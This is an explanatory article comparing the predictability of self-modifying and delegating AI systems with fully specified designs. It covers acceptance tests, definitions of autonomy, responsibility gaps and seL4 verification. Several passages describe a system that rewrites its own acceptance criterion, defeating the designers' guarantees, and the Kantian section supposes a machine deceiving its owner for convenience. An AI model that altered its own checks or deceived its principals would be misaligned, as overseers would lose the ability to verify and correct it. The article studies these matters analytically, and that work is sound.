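# Predictability of self-modifying and delegating AI systems compared with fully specified designs

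## What it means for an AI system to be specified, self-modifying, delegating or predictable

The predictability of an AI system is how well someone can say in advance what it will do. For much of the history of computing, prediction looked easy in principle because programs followed rules that people had written down, as the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s did. Other systems change themselves while they run. A few research programs of the same decade rewrote their own rules, and today's agents built on language models can edit their own notes, tools and code, or pass parts of a job to other agents. People often call such systems autonomous. In the sense of self-governance, this means that a system controls its own behaviour, though philosophers disagree about how much control is required.

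Whether a system that can change itself is less predictable than one that cannot depends on what "change" and "predict" mean. People use both words loosely, but the example of a very small machine is enough to define them precisely.

### A controller with ten inputs

A water pump controller might have ten yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the outlet valve is closed, whether the tank level is high and whether it is night. Its one yes-or-no output runs the pump or leaves it off. The inputs can occur in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, so the controller's whole behaviour fits in a table of 1,024 rows, with one output per row, and an engineer can read the whole table in a day.

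A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, written before anyone uses it. A precise specification can still be incomplete. For example, the rule "never run the pump while the outlet valve is closed" determines the 512 rows in which the valve is closed but not the other 512, so 2<sup>512</sup> different tables satisfy it. In a fully specified design, people wrote every rule of behaviour in advance, and no rule changes in use. They don't have to write a separate rule for each row. A rule-based system, which is a program that acts by applying explicit if-then rules to the facts it receives, can generate the whole table from three rules: if the valve is closed, stay off; otherwise, if the tank is high, run; otherwise, stay off.

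Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own rules, code, stored instructions, tools or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network responds). The controller would modify itself if, whenever an operator overrode the pump by hand, it flipped the answer in its table for that combination of inputs. With enough overrides, the table could become any of 2<sup>1024</sup> possible tables, a number with 309 digits. A computer checking a billion tables a second would get through about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> in a year, a negligible fraction of the total.

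An engineer therefore cannot feasibly check the tables, but can check the rule for rewriting them. The engineer can add a line to the rule that discards any proposed flip of a row in which the valve is closed. If the 512 valve-closed rows start as "off", they then stay "off" after any number of overrides, and the engineer can know this without knowing any future table. The added line is an acceptance test, meaning whatever decides whether a proposed self-modification stays. The 512 rows belong to the protected core, the part of a self-modifying system that the system cannot change. The acceptance test must belong to it too, because a controller that could delete the line could then flip the rows.

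Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a similar but more general result for systems that learn from examples. Their theorem depends mainly on the full set of versions that the system's rewriting policy can reach, and much less on the version now running. They measure the flexibility of that set by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the versions can between them produce every possible pattern of answers. For the pump controller, this is 1,024 if every row can change and 512 if the valve rows are protected. The usual statistical guarantees of learning, which hold whatever the source of the examples, survive self-modification if and only if the VC dimension stays below some fixed bound. A ten-input table always meets this condition, but a system that can keep giving itself new inputs, each of which doubles the table,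 may not.

Wang and his co-authors also propose two gates that every change must pass. The change must improve results on held-out data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family of limited flexibility chosen beforehand. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least the margin. They state that this holds only if the gates stay fixed, or if every change to the gates preserves the same limit. The result also assumes that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. That is a strong assumption for a system that acts on its surroundings, because its actions can change its later inputs. Running a pump today, for example, lowers the tank level that the system receives as input tomorrow.

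Delegation creates a different gap. Suppose that when both of two sensor-fault inputs read "yes", which happens in 256 of the 1,024 rows, the controller sends the decision to another system. If that system is a fixed formula, this is only a subroutine call, and the engineer can fill in the rows by computing the formula. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reserves the word "delegation" for more complex tasks in which authority and responsibility are handed over along with the work. In its account, the delegate's freedom is a matter of degree, since a request may prescribe the steps or state a broad objective that the delegate has to break down for itself. Once the delegate has some choice about how to do the task, the answers for the 256 rows depend on someone else's system. The valve is closed in 128 of those rows, so the valve rule also depends on the delegate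 unless the controller checks the reply before acting on it. The controller's behaviour can change whenever the delegate's does, even if the controller itself stays the same.

### Fixed and specified are different properties

Being unchanging and having rules written by people are separate properties, and a system can have either one, both or neither. A neural network with frozen weights, for example, does not change from one use to the next, but nobody wrote its rules. A training procedure adjusted the weights until the outputs were good enough.

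| | People wrote the rules of behaviour | Nobody wrote the rules of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in use | A pump table that engineers filled in | A network trained to run the pump, with frozen weights |
| Changes in use | A controller that swaps its summer table for a winter table on a set date | A controller that flips rows after overrides, or a network that keeps training on the job |

Only the top left cell is a fully specified design. Most language models in ordinary use sit at the top right. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) points out that such a model generally does not alter its weights while answering; what it picks up from a conversation changes its temporary internal state. If a frozen network had ten binary inputs, the lack of written rules would hardly matter, because anyone could run it 1,024 times and write down the answers. This quickly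 becomes impossible as the input grows, since a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions. General-purpose models also have no specification to verify them against, which is the first difficulty listed in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026).

Programmers have written programs that fit the bottom left cell for decades. Machine code can overwrite its own instructions, and *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) presents a formal model of programs that do so. They use an ordinary instruction that writes a value to a location. The same instruction can store a number in a register, and it counts as self-modifying only when it writes to a location that holds executable code. Because the overwriting instructions are in the program from the start, an analyst can analyze what the program may become.

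The controller that flips rows after overrides fits its category less clearly. People wrote its rule for rewriting rows but not the resulting rows, which depend on what the operators will do. Whether it counts as specified depends on whether the question is about the rule or the resulting rows.

### Redescribing a self-modifying program as a fixed one

A paradox about learning machines, raised by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), could undermine the distinction between self-modifying and fully specified systems. A machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history, so it seems they cannot change when the machine learns. Turing agreed that these rules are fixed, but answered that learning changes rules of a lesser kind, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared them to the Constitution of the United States without explaining the parallel;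 presumably he meant that laws can change while the procedure for changing them stays the same.

The pump controller can be redescribed as a fixed program whose data change. The table is stored in memory as 1,024 bits. The program reads the ten inputs, looks up the matching bit, sends it to the pump, and then flips a bit if an operator intervenes and the valve test allows it. Every self-modifying program can be redescribed this way, by treating its changing code as data for an interpreter that stays the same. *Pimp my fixpoint* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of tilings, restates the classical theorem behind this, which is that a single fixed program can run any other program supplied to it as data.

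Self-modification adds no computing power, because whatever a self-modifying program can compute, some fixed program can compute too. A machine therefore can't escape the limits of programs by rewriting itself.

Describing a self-rewriting system as a fixed interpreter that reads a changing table does not make it any easier to check. The interpreter's behaviour depends on the table as well as the inputs, so a complete list of its cases has 2<sup>1024</sup> × 2<sup>10</sup> = 2<sup>1034</sup> entries. The redescription moves the large number from the program to the data. A proof that the interpreter works correctly establishes that it will carry out whatever table it holds next July, but not what that table will be. The two designs differ in how much people know on the day they check the system. They can see every row of a fixed table, whereas part of what will determine the rewriting system's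 behaviour has not happened yet.

Whether a system is "self-modifying" seems to depend on how it is described. Koch accepts this and requires anyone who uses the term to say where the system's boundary lies. A model adjusted by an outside trainer does not modify itself, though a system that includes both the model and the trainer may. He also separates a change of state from a change of rule. A counter of pump starts is state, because its value changes under the same law. A row of the table is a rule, in his broad sense of a fairly stable structure that constrains a whole class of operations, and changing it makes the pump behave differently every time those inputs recur.

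### Five senses of predictability

Zhou and colleagues define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators of an AI system's validity, such as its performance or safety. This means anticipating whether the system will succeed, not the exact steps it will take. They give the example of six self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can tell from the road or the weather when to avoid using it. Two others are not predictable in this way, because those conditions reveal no pattern in their failures. Zhou and colleagues prefer systems that are "predictably valid" to ones that are merely right on average, and they consider proof of correctness for every input out of reach for general-purpose AI.

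People mean at least five things when they call a machine predictable, and a system can be predictable in one sense without being predictable in the others.

The simplest kind of predictability is repeatable output, where the same input gives the same result each time. The fixed pump table has this property, and American regulators require it of flight-critical software. Language-model agents mostly lack it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. It scored consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. All the models scored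 low. The researchers had set the models' deliberate randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, which excluded reasoning models. In the remaining models, the variation came from other sources, such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose only slightly while accuracy climbed.

Simulating a system in advance means running a copy first and observing what it does. This requires repeatable output and a copy that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs as the original. For the fixed table, this is trivial. To simulate the rewriting controller's behaviour next July, an engineer would need to know every override between now and then.

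A person may also forecast what a system will do without running it. Even a small, fixed and fully specified program can be unpredictable to someone who sees only its replies. Turing described a program he had put on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Trying every input at two seconds each would take some 600 million years, though someone who had the program could work out any answer by simulating it. Turing also wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not done the calculation carefully enough.

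Forecasting whether an AI will succeed is a little easier than forecasting how it will behave, but people do both badly. Zhou and colleagues report experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants judged an AI as they would a person, distrusting it after one mistake on an easy question and trusting it too much after one success on a hard one. The participants' forecasts had an average Brier score (the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better) of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor. Answering "50%" every time would also have scored 0.25. Statistical predictors did better. One method rates each task's demands on 18 scales and learns from a model's past results. Given one task that a model passed and one that it failed, the method gave the passed task the higher chance of success about 84% of the time, and 81% on kinds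 of task absent from its training data. The test covered 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1, and all of them were fixed.

A simple system's errors can still be hard to predict. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sends every customer complaint to the same department. Anyone can predict its output, but predicting when it will be wrong requires knowing where each complaint belongs, which is the problem the classifier was meant to solve.

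A guarantee is a proved statement that some property holds for every input covered by stated assumptions. For the fixed table, 1,024 checks are enough to prove one. Larger programs need a mathematical proof, and there are limits to what anyone can prove about programs in general. Nobody can say, by simulation or forecasting, what the rewriting controller will do on a given night in July, but it is guaranteed not to run the pump against a closed valve.

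In the last sense, a system is predictable if its error rate is known. Engineers rely on this sense when proof is unavailable. Aviation aims at no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a figure that Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model for AI. A known rate lets people plan even though they can't tell which flight will fail, but it applies only to the version tested, under the test conditions. Demonstrating the aviation figure by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, and a system that rewrites itself every week would need new testing after each rewrite. An average rate can also mislead about harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the failures of AI agents as mostly benign, with a few catastrophic ones. For systems that act on their surroundings or keep a memory, it adds two properties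 to the usual measures: recoverability, roughly whether the system can get back to a good state, and governability, whether people can keep it under control.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in a narrower sense, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Recent models have become noticeably better at giving confidence levels that are right on average, but not consistently better at telling their own successes from their failures. The agents gave these ratings after finishing each task, so the figures provide little evidence about what anyone could have known beforehand.

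### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Self-modifying systems can change different parts of themselves, and which parts they change makes a large difference to what people can still predict. Koch separates the rules that govern a system's operation, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria used to judge the changes. In the pump controller, the rows are the rules, the procedure that flips a row after an override is the mechanism, and the valve test is the criterion.

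If the controller can alter only its rows, the engineer's proof about the valve holds. If it can also alter the mechanism that flips rows, it might wait for three overrides before flipping one, or flip ten similar rows at once. Its path is then harder to predict, but the proof still holds as long as every flip has to pass the valve test. If the controller can replace that test with, say, "accept the change if it lowers the electricity bill", the proof no longer holds, even if no row has changed yet.

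Koch turns these into four regimes: fixed, local (a low-level rule changes), structural (a higher rule or a mechanism changes) and evaluative (a criterion changes). He finds no uncontroversial example of the evaluative kind among current AI systems, where designers generally set the criterion or some further criterion behind it. Any definite judgement that a new criterion is better than the old one relies on some standard that stays fixed while the judgement is made, although that standard may itself change later. Koch offers a classification and reports no experiments, and in large networks it may be hard to tell a rule from a mechanism. The classification does help avoid the common mistake of treating a dramatic change in behaviour as evidence of a deep change in the system, since changing a single low-level rule can have large effects.

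The systems built since the 1980s differ widely, but the same four questions apply to each: what the system could change, what decided whether a change stayed, what remained fixed, and how people's predictions compared with what happened. In the pump controller, the rows could change, the valve test decided whether a change stayed, and everything else, including the test, remained fixed. The fourth question can be answered only where somebody committed to a prediction beforehand, as a forecast, a specification or a proof.

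## Autonomy defined as self-governance

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). People apply it to regions that want independence from a larger state, to patients who decide on their own treatment, and to machines. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler takes governance in machines to mean control, as in the governor that controls the speed of a steam engine. A self-governing machine controls itself, or at least some relevant part of what it does, and it lacks autonomy to the extent that outside forces control it.

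Controlling something does not require control over everything that affects it. Wheeler takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and gives the example of a skilled footballer who controls a free kick by allowing for the wind, even though the wind is outside the player's control. Similarly, a machine might control its own behaviour even though people built it and its surroundings affect it. It is harder to say which kinds of control count towards autonomy and how much of each a machine needs.

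### Boden's three aspects of control

Wheeler builds on the work of Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who in 1996 distinguished three aspects of control that matter for autonomy.

One factor is history, meaning how far experience, rather than initial programming, has shaped the mechanisms that direct a system's behaviour. Suppose two pump controllers leave the factory with the same table and flip rows in it after operators override them. After a year at different sites with different operators, they would respond differently to the same inputs. On Wheeler's reading, Boden thinks learning matters because it gives otherwise identical systems this kind of individuality.

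Another is self-generation, meaning how far the mechanisms arose within the system instead of coming from a designer. Wheeler's example is a computer simulation of flocking that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird followed three rules, which were roughly to avoid getting too close to the others, avoid getting too far away, and match their speed. No rule described a flock, but the birds formed flocks that stayed together while steering around obstacles. Slime moulds and some chemical reactions also organise themselves this way, so self-organisation is not enough for autonomy.

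The remaining aspect is reflection, which is how far a system can examine its own mechanisms and selectively change them. The standard example is conscious human thought, such as thinking about a habit and deciding to change it. Wheeler suggests that the best artificial models of reflection may still come from classical AI, whose programs manipulate explicit, language-like rules. The pump controller does not reflect, because it flips whichever row the operator overrode, subject to the valve test, without evaluating whether the change is an improvement.

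Each aspect comes in degrees, and Wheeler treats the three as axes of a space, with more autonomy further along each axis. A system that is ahead of another on all three axes is more autonomous. But the scheme has no rule for weighing one axis against another, so it can't rank a system that learns a great deal but never reflects against one that reflects but hardly learns.

Wheeler argues that, beyond these aspects, full autonomy requires an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. A machine could learn, organise itself and edit its own rules while still pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it. Wheeler leaves open what would make a plan the machine's own, and whether the machine would have to be conscious. Revising values may be easier to mechanise. He cites neuroscience-based work by Niker and colleagues, who argue that the brain takes on new beliefs,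 desires and values by Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities based on evidence and which AI programs have used for decades.

### Stricter and looser definitions

Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that AI and robotics researchers used "autonomous" loosely, for properties that already had more precise names. He argued that in biology, philosophy, ethics and law, the word always refers to making one's own laws. He thought robots would need this stronger property, not just self-regulation, because everyday surroundings keep producing situations a robot has never met. This implies that robots with this ability would be somewhat less predictable, since nobody can write the right rule in advance for a situation nobody foresaw.

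Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, took a biological approach and related a robot's intelligence to whether its behaviour helps maintain the robot. For example, recharging its battery in time would count, no matter who wrote the rule.

Space engineers needed a more practical definition, because a radio exchange with a distant probe can take over 40 minutes. In *Autonomous and Autonomic Systems*, Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can achieve its goals without human intervention, and autonomic if it can configure, optimise, heal and protect itself. Sterritt, Rouff and colleagues, in *Next Generation System and Software Architectures*, call the first self-governance and the second self-management. For example, a probe might be able to choose which asteroid to study but unable to recover when radiation corrupts its memory.

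A system can modify itself without making its own laws. Truszkowski and colleagues describe a NASA prototype that included a program called FIRE, which searched a store of known fixes for spacecraft faults. When none worked, the system paged a human analyst. FIRE then added the analyst's solution to its store, so it gained rules during use, but only ones that a person had devised.

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares 12 definitions by states and international organisations and then proposes a new one. In Taddeo and Blanchard's view, an autonomous system must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention. A landmine does not meet this condition because it only reacts to a trigger, but both rule-based and learning systems can. Taddeo and Blanchard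 treat adaptability as a separate, optional property. They define it as the ability of a system to change its own transition rules, which determine how one state leads to the next.

The boundary between the two properties is less clear for neural networks. Taddeo and Blanchard count a network's weights among its internal states, but the weights also determine how the network responds, so changing them looks like a change of rule as well. Under Koch's distinction between state and rule, it would count as a change of rule.

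The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons defines autonomy more by the operator's role than by the machine's internal workings. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revised directive shortened the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the change made little difference. The definition also covers weapons that an operator supervises, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

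Under a test like this, the same machine can be autonomous or not depending on its orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself but is semi-autonomous in practice because an operator reportedly has to approve each strike. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

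Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define an AI agent's autonomy as its capacity to act without external direction or control. Like Boden, they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The European Union's legal definition of an AI system likewise refers to "varying levels of autonomy".

Three machines show how far these definitions diverge. The first, from Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz's *Autonomy Reconsidered*, is a thermostat with no memory that turns an air conditioner on when the room reaches a set temperature and off when the room is cooler. The second is an autopilot that keeps an aircraft on a set path by rules that engineers wrote, and disengages if bad weather means it can no longer guarantee the path. The third is a hypothetical software agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that raise its score on a test its developers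 chose.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Fixed autopilot | Self-rewriting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boden's three aspects | Zero on all three | Close to zero on all three | High on history; reflection and self-generation depend on how it produces its changes |
| Makes its own laws | No | No | Partly: it writes rules, but people chose the test |
| Achieves its goals without human intervention | Yes | Yes, until it disengages | Yes, if nobody has to approve its changes or actions |
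| Manages itself (configures, optimises, heals, protects) | No | Only if it can deal with its own faults | To some extent |
| Changes its internal states without another agent's intervention | No, as it has no memory | Yes, if it keeps track of its flight and changes mode by itself | Yes, and it changes its transition rules too |
| Needs no further operator intervention once activated (adapted from weapons) | Yes | Yes, until it disengages | Depends on its permissions |

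The thermostat fully passes two of these tests and fails the rest. Adding a clock that lowers the set temperature at night might be enough for it to pass the internal-state test too, but it would not be much harder to predict. An agent that rewrites all its code but needs permission for every action would fail the operator test while scoring high on Boden's scale.

### Whether autonomy makes a system unpredictable

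An autonomous system controls its own behaviour, but others may still be able to predict it, because prediction depends on knowledge and control is only one way of getting that knowledge. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses without controlling the Moon. People often infer that an autonomous system must be unpredictable because they assume that predicting a system requires controlling it.

Wheeler, again drawing on Dennett, notes that people can sometimes control a self-controlling system because it responds to its surroundings in predictable ways. Anyone can make the thermostat start the air conditioner by letting in hot air. An agent can also give up control to become less predictable, for instance by tossing a coin so that a rival can't anticipate its choice.

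Some definitions include unpredictability from the start. A 2018 Chinese definition of lethal autonomous weapons, one of the 12 that Taddeo and Blanchard collected, requires that the device can learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list a 2023 definition of agentic AI, by Shavit and colleagues, that covers only systems whose behaviour nobody has specified in advance. Under the second definition, a fully specified design cannot be agentic. Such definitions make the inference from autonomy to unpredictability hold largely because of their wording, and it doesn't carry over to looser definitions. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's standard. Its basic rule can be stated in one sentence, although the transmitter it strikes depends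 on which ones are switched on.

Goodrich and colleagues offer a way to separate two of the things that people might want to predict. A robot's behaviour potential is the set of all courses of events that its program can produce within a time limit. Its success potential is the subset that reaches the goal. "Fulfilment" is the ratio of their sizes:

fulfilment = |success potential| / |behaviour potential|

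If the air conditioner is powerful enough and the time limit long enough, every course of events that the thermostat can produce brings the room to the set temperature, so its fulfilment is 1. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is autonomous in the sense of needing no human help, but not in the sense of being capable of many interesting behaviours. People can easily predict what it will do because it has few possible behaviours, and they can predict that it will succeed because its fulfilment is 1.

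The same paper describes a simulated robot that crosses a grid of 17 by 17 squares by following a fixed table of best moves. In one version, the robot moves in the intended direction only 40% of the time, and fulfilment is low. Its best moves keep it near the start because it would probably hit a wall in the narrow passages that lead to the goal. In another version, its moves work 90% of the time, it has more time, distant rewards carry more weight, and fulfilment is high. The robot never rewrites its table in either version, but chance in its movements still makes its exact path unpredictable. A self-rewriting system would usually have a larger behaviour potential, and so a less predictable path, but its fulfilment could be higher or lower.

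Boden's three aspects also affect prediction differently. History most undermines a forecast made on the day of installation, as the pump controller's dependence on future overrides showed. Taddeo and Blanchard similarly attribute unpredictability to adaptability, which they treat as separate from autonomy. They quote a 2017 report by the UN's disarmament research institute, which points out that a system that keeps learning is no longer the one people verified. Self-generation is less of an obstacle, because anyone with Reynolds's three rules and the birds' starting positions can simulate where the flock goes. The effect of reflection depends largely on whether the system can alter its own acceptance test.

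A system's past learning can make it hard to predict even after it has stopped changing. Wheeler describes work by Szegedy and colleagues on a network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures. When they altered some car pictures too slightly for people to notice, the network classified the altered pictures as "not cars". Most people would have predicted that it would still classify them as cars, and the error did not depend on any further learning.

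Giving a machine more control can also deprive people of information they need to predict what it will do. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe took over monitoring its own health from ground control and stopped sending detailed measurements home unless something was wrong. Sterritt and colleagues report that the operators lost their intuitive feel for the craft and could no longer run its data through simulations. Engineers later had the probe send summaries to restore some of the missing context.

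Restricting a machine's control can make it more predictable without making it safer. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Wheeler's summary of the preliminary crash report, the software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but the engineers had left out emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. Few people could have predicted how the software would classify her, but anyone who knew the design would have known that the car would not make an emergency stop.

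### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for what learning machines do, because their behaviour is unpredictable. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control. The makers and operators of a machine that learns in use cannot, in principle, predict its future behaviour, so they cannot fairly be blamed for it. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

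The premise about prediction is too broad, because the makers of the pump controller can guarantee its valve rule without predicting its future rows. If they left out the valve test and the controller ran the pump against a closed valve, they could hardly excuse this by saying that learning machines are unpredictable. The argument works best for harms that nobody could have ruled out or predicted in any sense, including as a known rate of failure.

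In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call Matthias's position "fatalism". They agree that learning systems make prediction harder, but they think he describes only one of four responsibility gaps, the one in culpability, or blame. The second gap is in moral accountability, as when a doctor who relied on an AI system can't explain a diagnosis to the patient. The third is in public accountability, when citizens can't get an explanation of an official decision. The fourth is in active responsibility, when engineers or managers are unaware of their duty to prevent harm or not motivated to fulfil it.

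They also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. An automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences. After a crash, each may have a legitimate excuse. Large bureaucracies and companies produced this "problem of many hands" long before machine learning, so fully specifying every machine's design would not remove it.

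Their most direct answer to Matthias is that people can be to blame for using a system they know is unpredictable, even if they did not foresee the particular harm it causes. If a trained commander knowingly sends such a system on a mission and it unlawfully kills civilians, the commander is culpable for that decision. The same applies to a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

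This answer seems right, but only where someone knew about the risk and had the power to stop it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that the answer is more controversial for developers, who often have less say in such decisions, and that some culpability gaps are unavoidable. The philosophers Simpson and Müller find such gaps acceptable if engineers have made the risk of failure as low as technically feasible, just as a bridge may collapse without anyone being at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. Self-modification makes setting such standards harder, because a standard the system met at release may not fit later versions.

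### Autonomy as acting for reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that people who fear autonomous machines will escape moral limits confuse autonomy with independence, which is freedom from outside control. In the Kantian tradition, an autonomous agent gives itself a law that comes from reason, and this law limits what the agent can do.

Hooker and Kim distinguish action from mere behaviour. A hiccup can be explained only by its physical causes, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can also be explained by the person's reasons, even if they are poor ones. Only behaviour that can be explained by reasons is autonomous action. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and since the validity of a reason doesn't depend on who has it, they must remain coherent on the assumption that everyone who has them acts the same way. Hooker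 and Kim call this the generalization principle. They hold that ethical principles are simply conditions for this kind of coherence, which implies that no autonomous action is unethical.

Lying for convenience fails the test because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer be convenient. Office workers told the police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was hiding. Their lie passes the test because their aim was to avoid tipping off the police, and they would still achieve it if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

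To apply the principle to a machine, Hooker and Kim require that if-then rules ultimately govern it and that the "if" part of each rule give the true reason for the action. They imagine an ambulance with many narrow rules, each of which permits the siren on a non-emergency trip between two particular places at a particular hour. If every ambulance followed any one of these rules, little would change. But the real reason behind all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren to save time, other drivers would ignore sirens. The designer must therefore test the general rule of using the siren to save time.

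None of the three machines in the table clearly qualifies as autonomous on this view. The thermostat and the autopilot follow rules that people made for their own reasons. The self-rewriting agent may write its own rules, but if a neural network selects its actions, Hooker and Kim regard the network's output as a cause of the behaviour, not a reason for it. To qualify, the agent would also have to supply coherent reasons and test them. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason for almost anything it does, so producing one doesn't establish that it explains the behaviour.

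A machine that met the Kantian standard would be more predictable in one respect, because people could rule out certain actions, such as lying for convenience. Much like the valve test, the principle would block some outputs and leave the rest open, so people could not use it to predict which permissible action the machine would choose. Applying the principle is also much harder than checking a valve, because the result depends on what the machine may rationally believe about how others would respond. Two machines with different evidence about drivers could reach different verdicts on the same use of a siren.

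A deeper problem is that the conclusion is true by definition. If a machine deceives its owner for convenience, Hooker and Kim would say it was merely behaving, not acting autonomously. Someone trying to predict a particular machine would first have to know whether it will act autonomously next time, which is as hard as the original question. Hooker and Kim accept that they offer no engineering solution and say a better concept of autonomy has to come first. Meanwhile, they suggest applying the ethical principles to the people who design the machines.

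## Software proved to meet its specification

An engineer can prove the pump controller's valve rule by checking all 1,024 rows of its table. An operating system has far too many possible states to check this way, but formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, can still provide guarantees about it. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

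seL4 comes about as close to a fully specified design as working software does. People wrote its 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and none of them changes while the kernel runs.

### From the specification to the code

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation must achieve. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements them efficiently.

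The scheduler, which chooses the program that runs next, shows the difference. The abstract specification lets it pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. The executable specification narrows this to a search through a set of queues, starting with the highest priority. The C code carries out the same search with pointers and arrays.

The team then proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, meaning that everything it can do is something the abstract specification allows. They began by defining which states of the two descriptions correspond. For example, a set of waiting programs in one might correspond to several queues in the other. For every operation, they then proved a statement of this form:

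If abstract state *a* corresponds to detailed state *d*, and the detailed description can move from *d* to *d*′, then the abstract specification allows a move from *a* to some state *a*′ that corresponds to *d*′.

If this holds for every operation, the two descriptions will continue to correspond however long the kernel runs. The team used the same method to prove that the C code refines the executable specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

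Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that every operation must preserve (for example, that each link in a list points to the right item). People supplied the ideas, and a program called Isabelle checked that every step followed from the ones before. The proof has about 200,000 lines. It doesn't assume that other software behaves well, so it holds even if that software is buggy or malicious.

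### Properties, effort and assumptions

The proof guarantees that the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop or follows an invalid pointer, and that no malformed request from another program can subvert it. Klein and his co-authors wrote that they could "predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". The precision of a prediction depends on how detailed the specification is. Someone who has read only the abstract specification knows that the scheduler will pick a program that is ready, but needs the executable specification to work out which one.

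Before the team began checking the C code in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in it. The verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. Ordinary use had therefore given the developers a poor idea of how many defects remained.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse, and the team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

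The guarantee also depends on assumptions. The 2009 proof covers the C code, so it assumes that the compiler translates that code correctly into machine instructions. Researchers later removed this assumption by extending the proof to the compiled program. The 2009 proof also assumes that the assembly code is correct, that 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in a proper state, and that the hardware works, so the kernel can still crash if a faulty memory chip flips a bit.

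### Rice's theorem

No program can automatically check every other program against its specification. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, rather than how their text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can tell correctly, in every case, whether a given program has it.

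The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the solver on its own code, then runs forever if the solver outputs "stops" and stops if it outputs "runs forever". The solver would therefore be wrong about that program.

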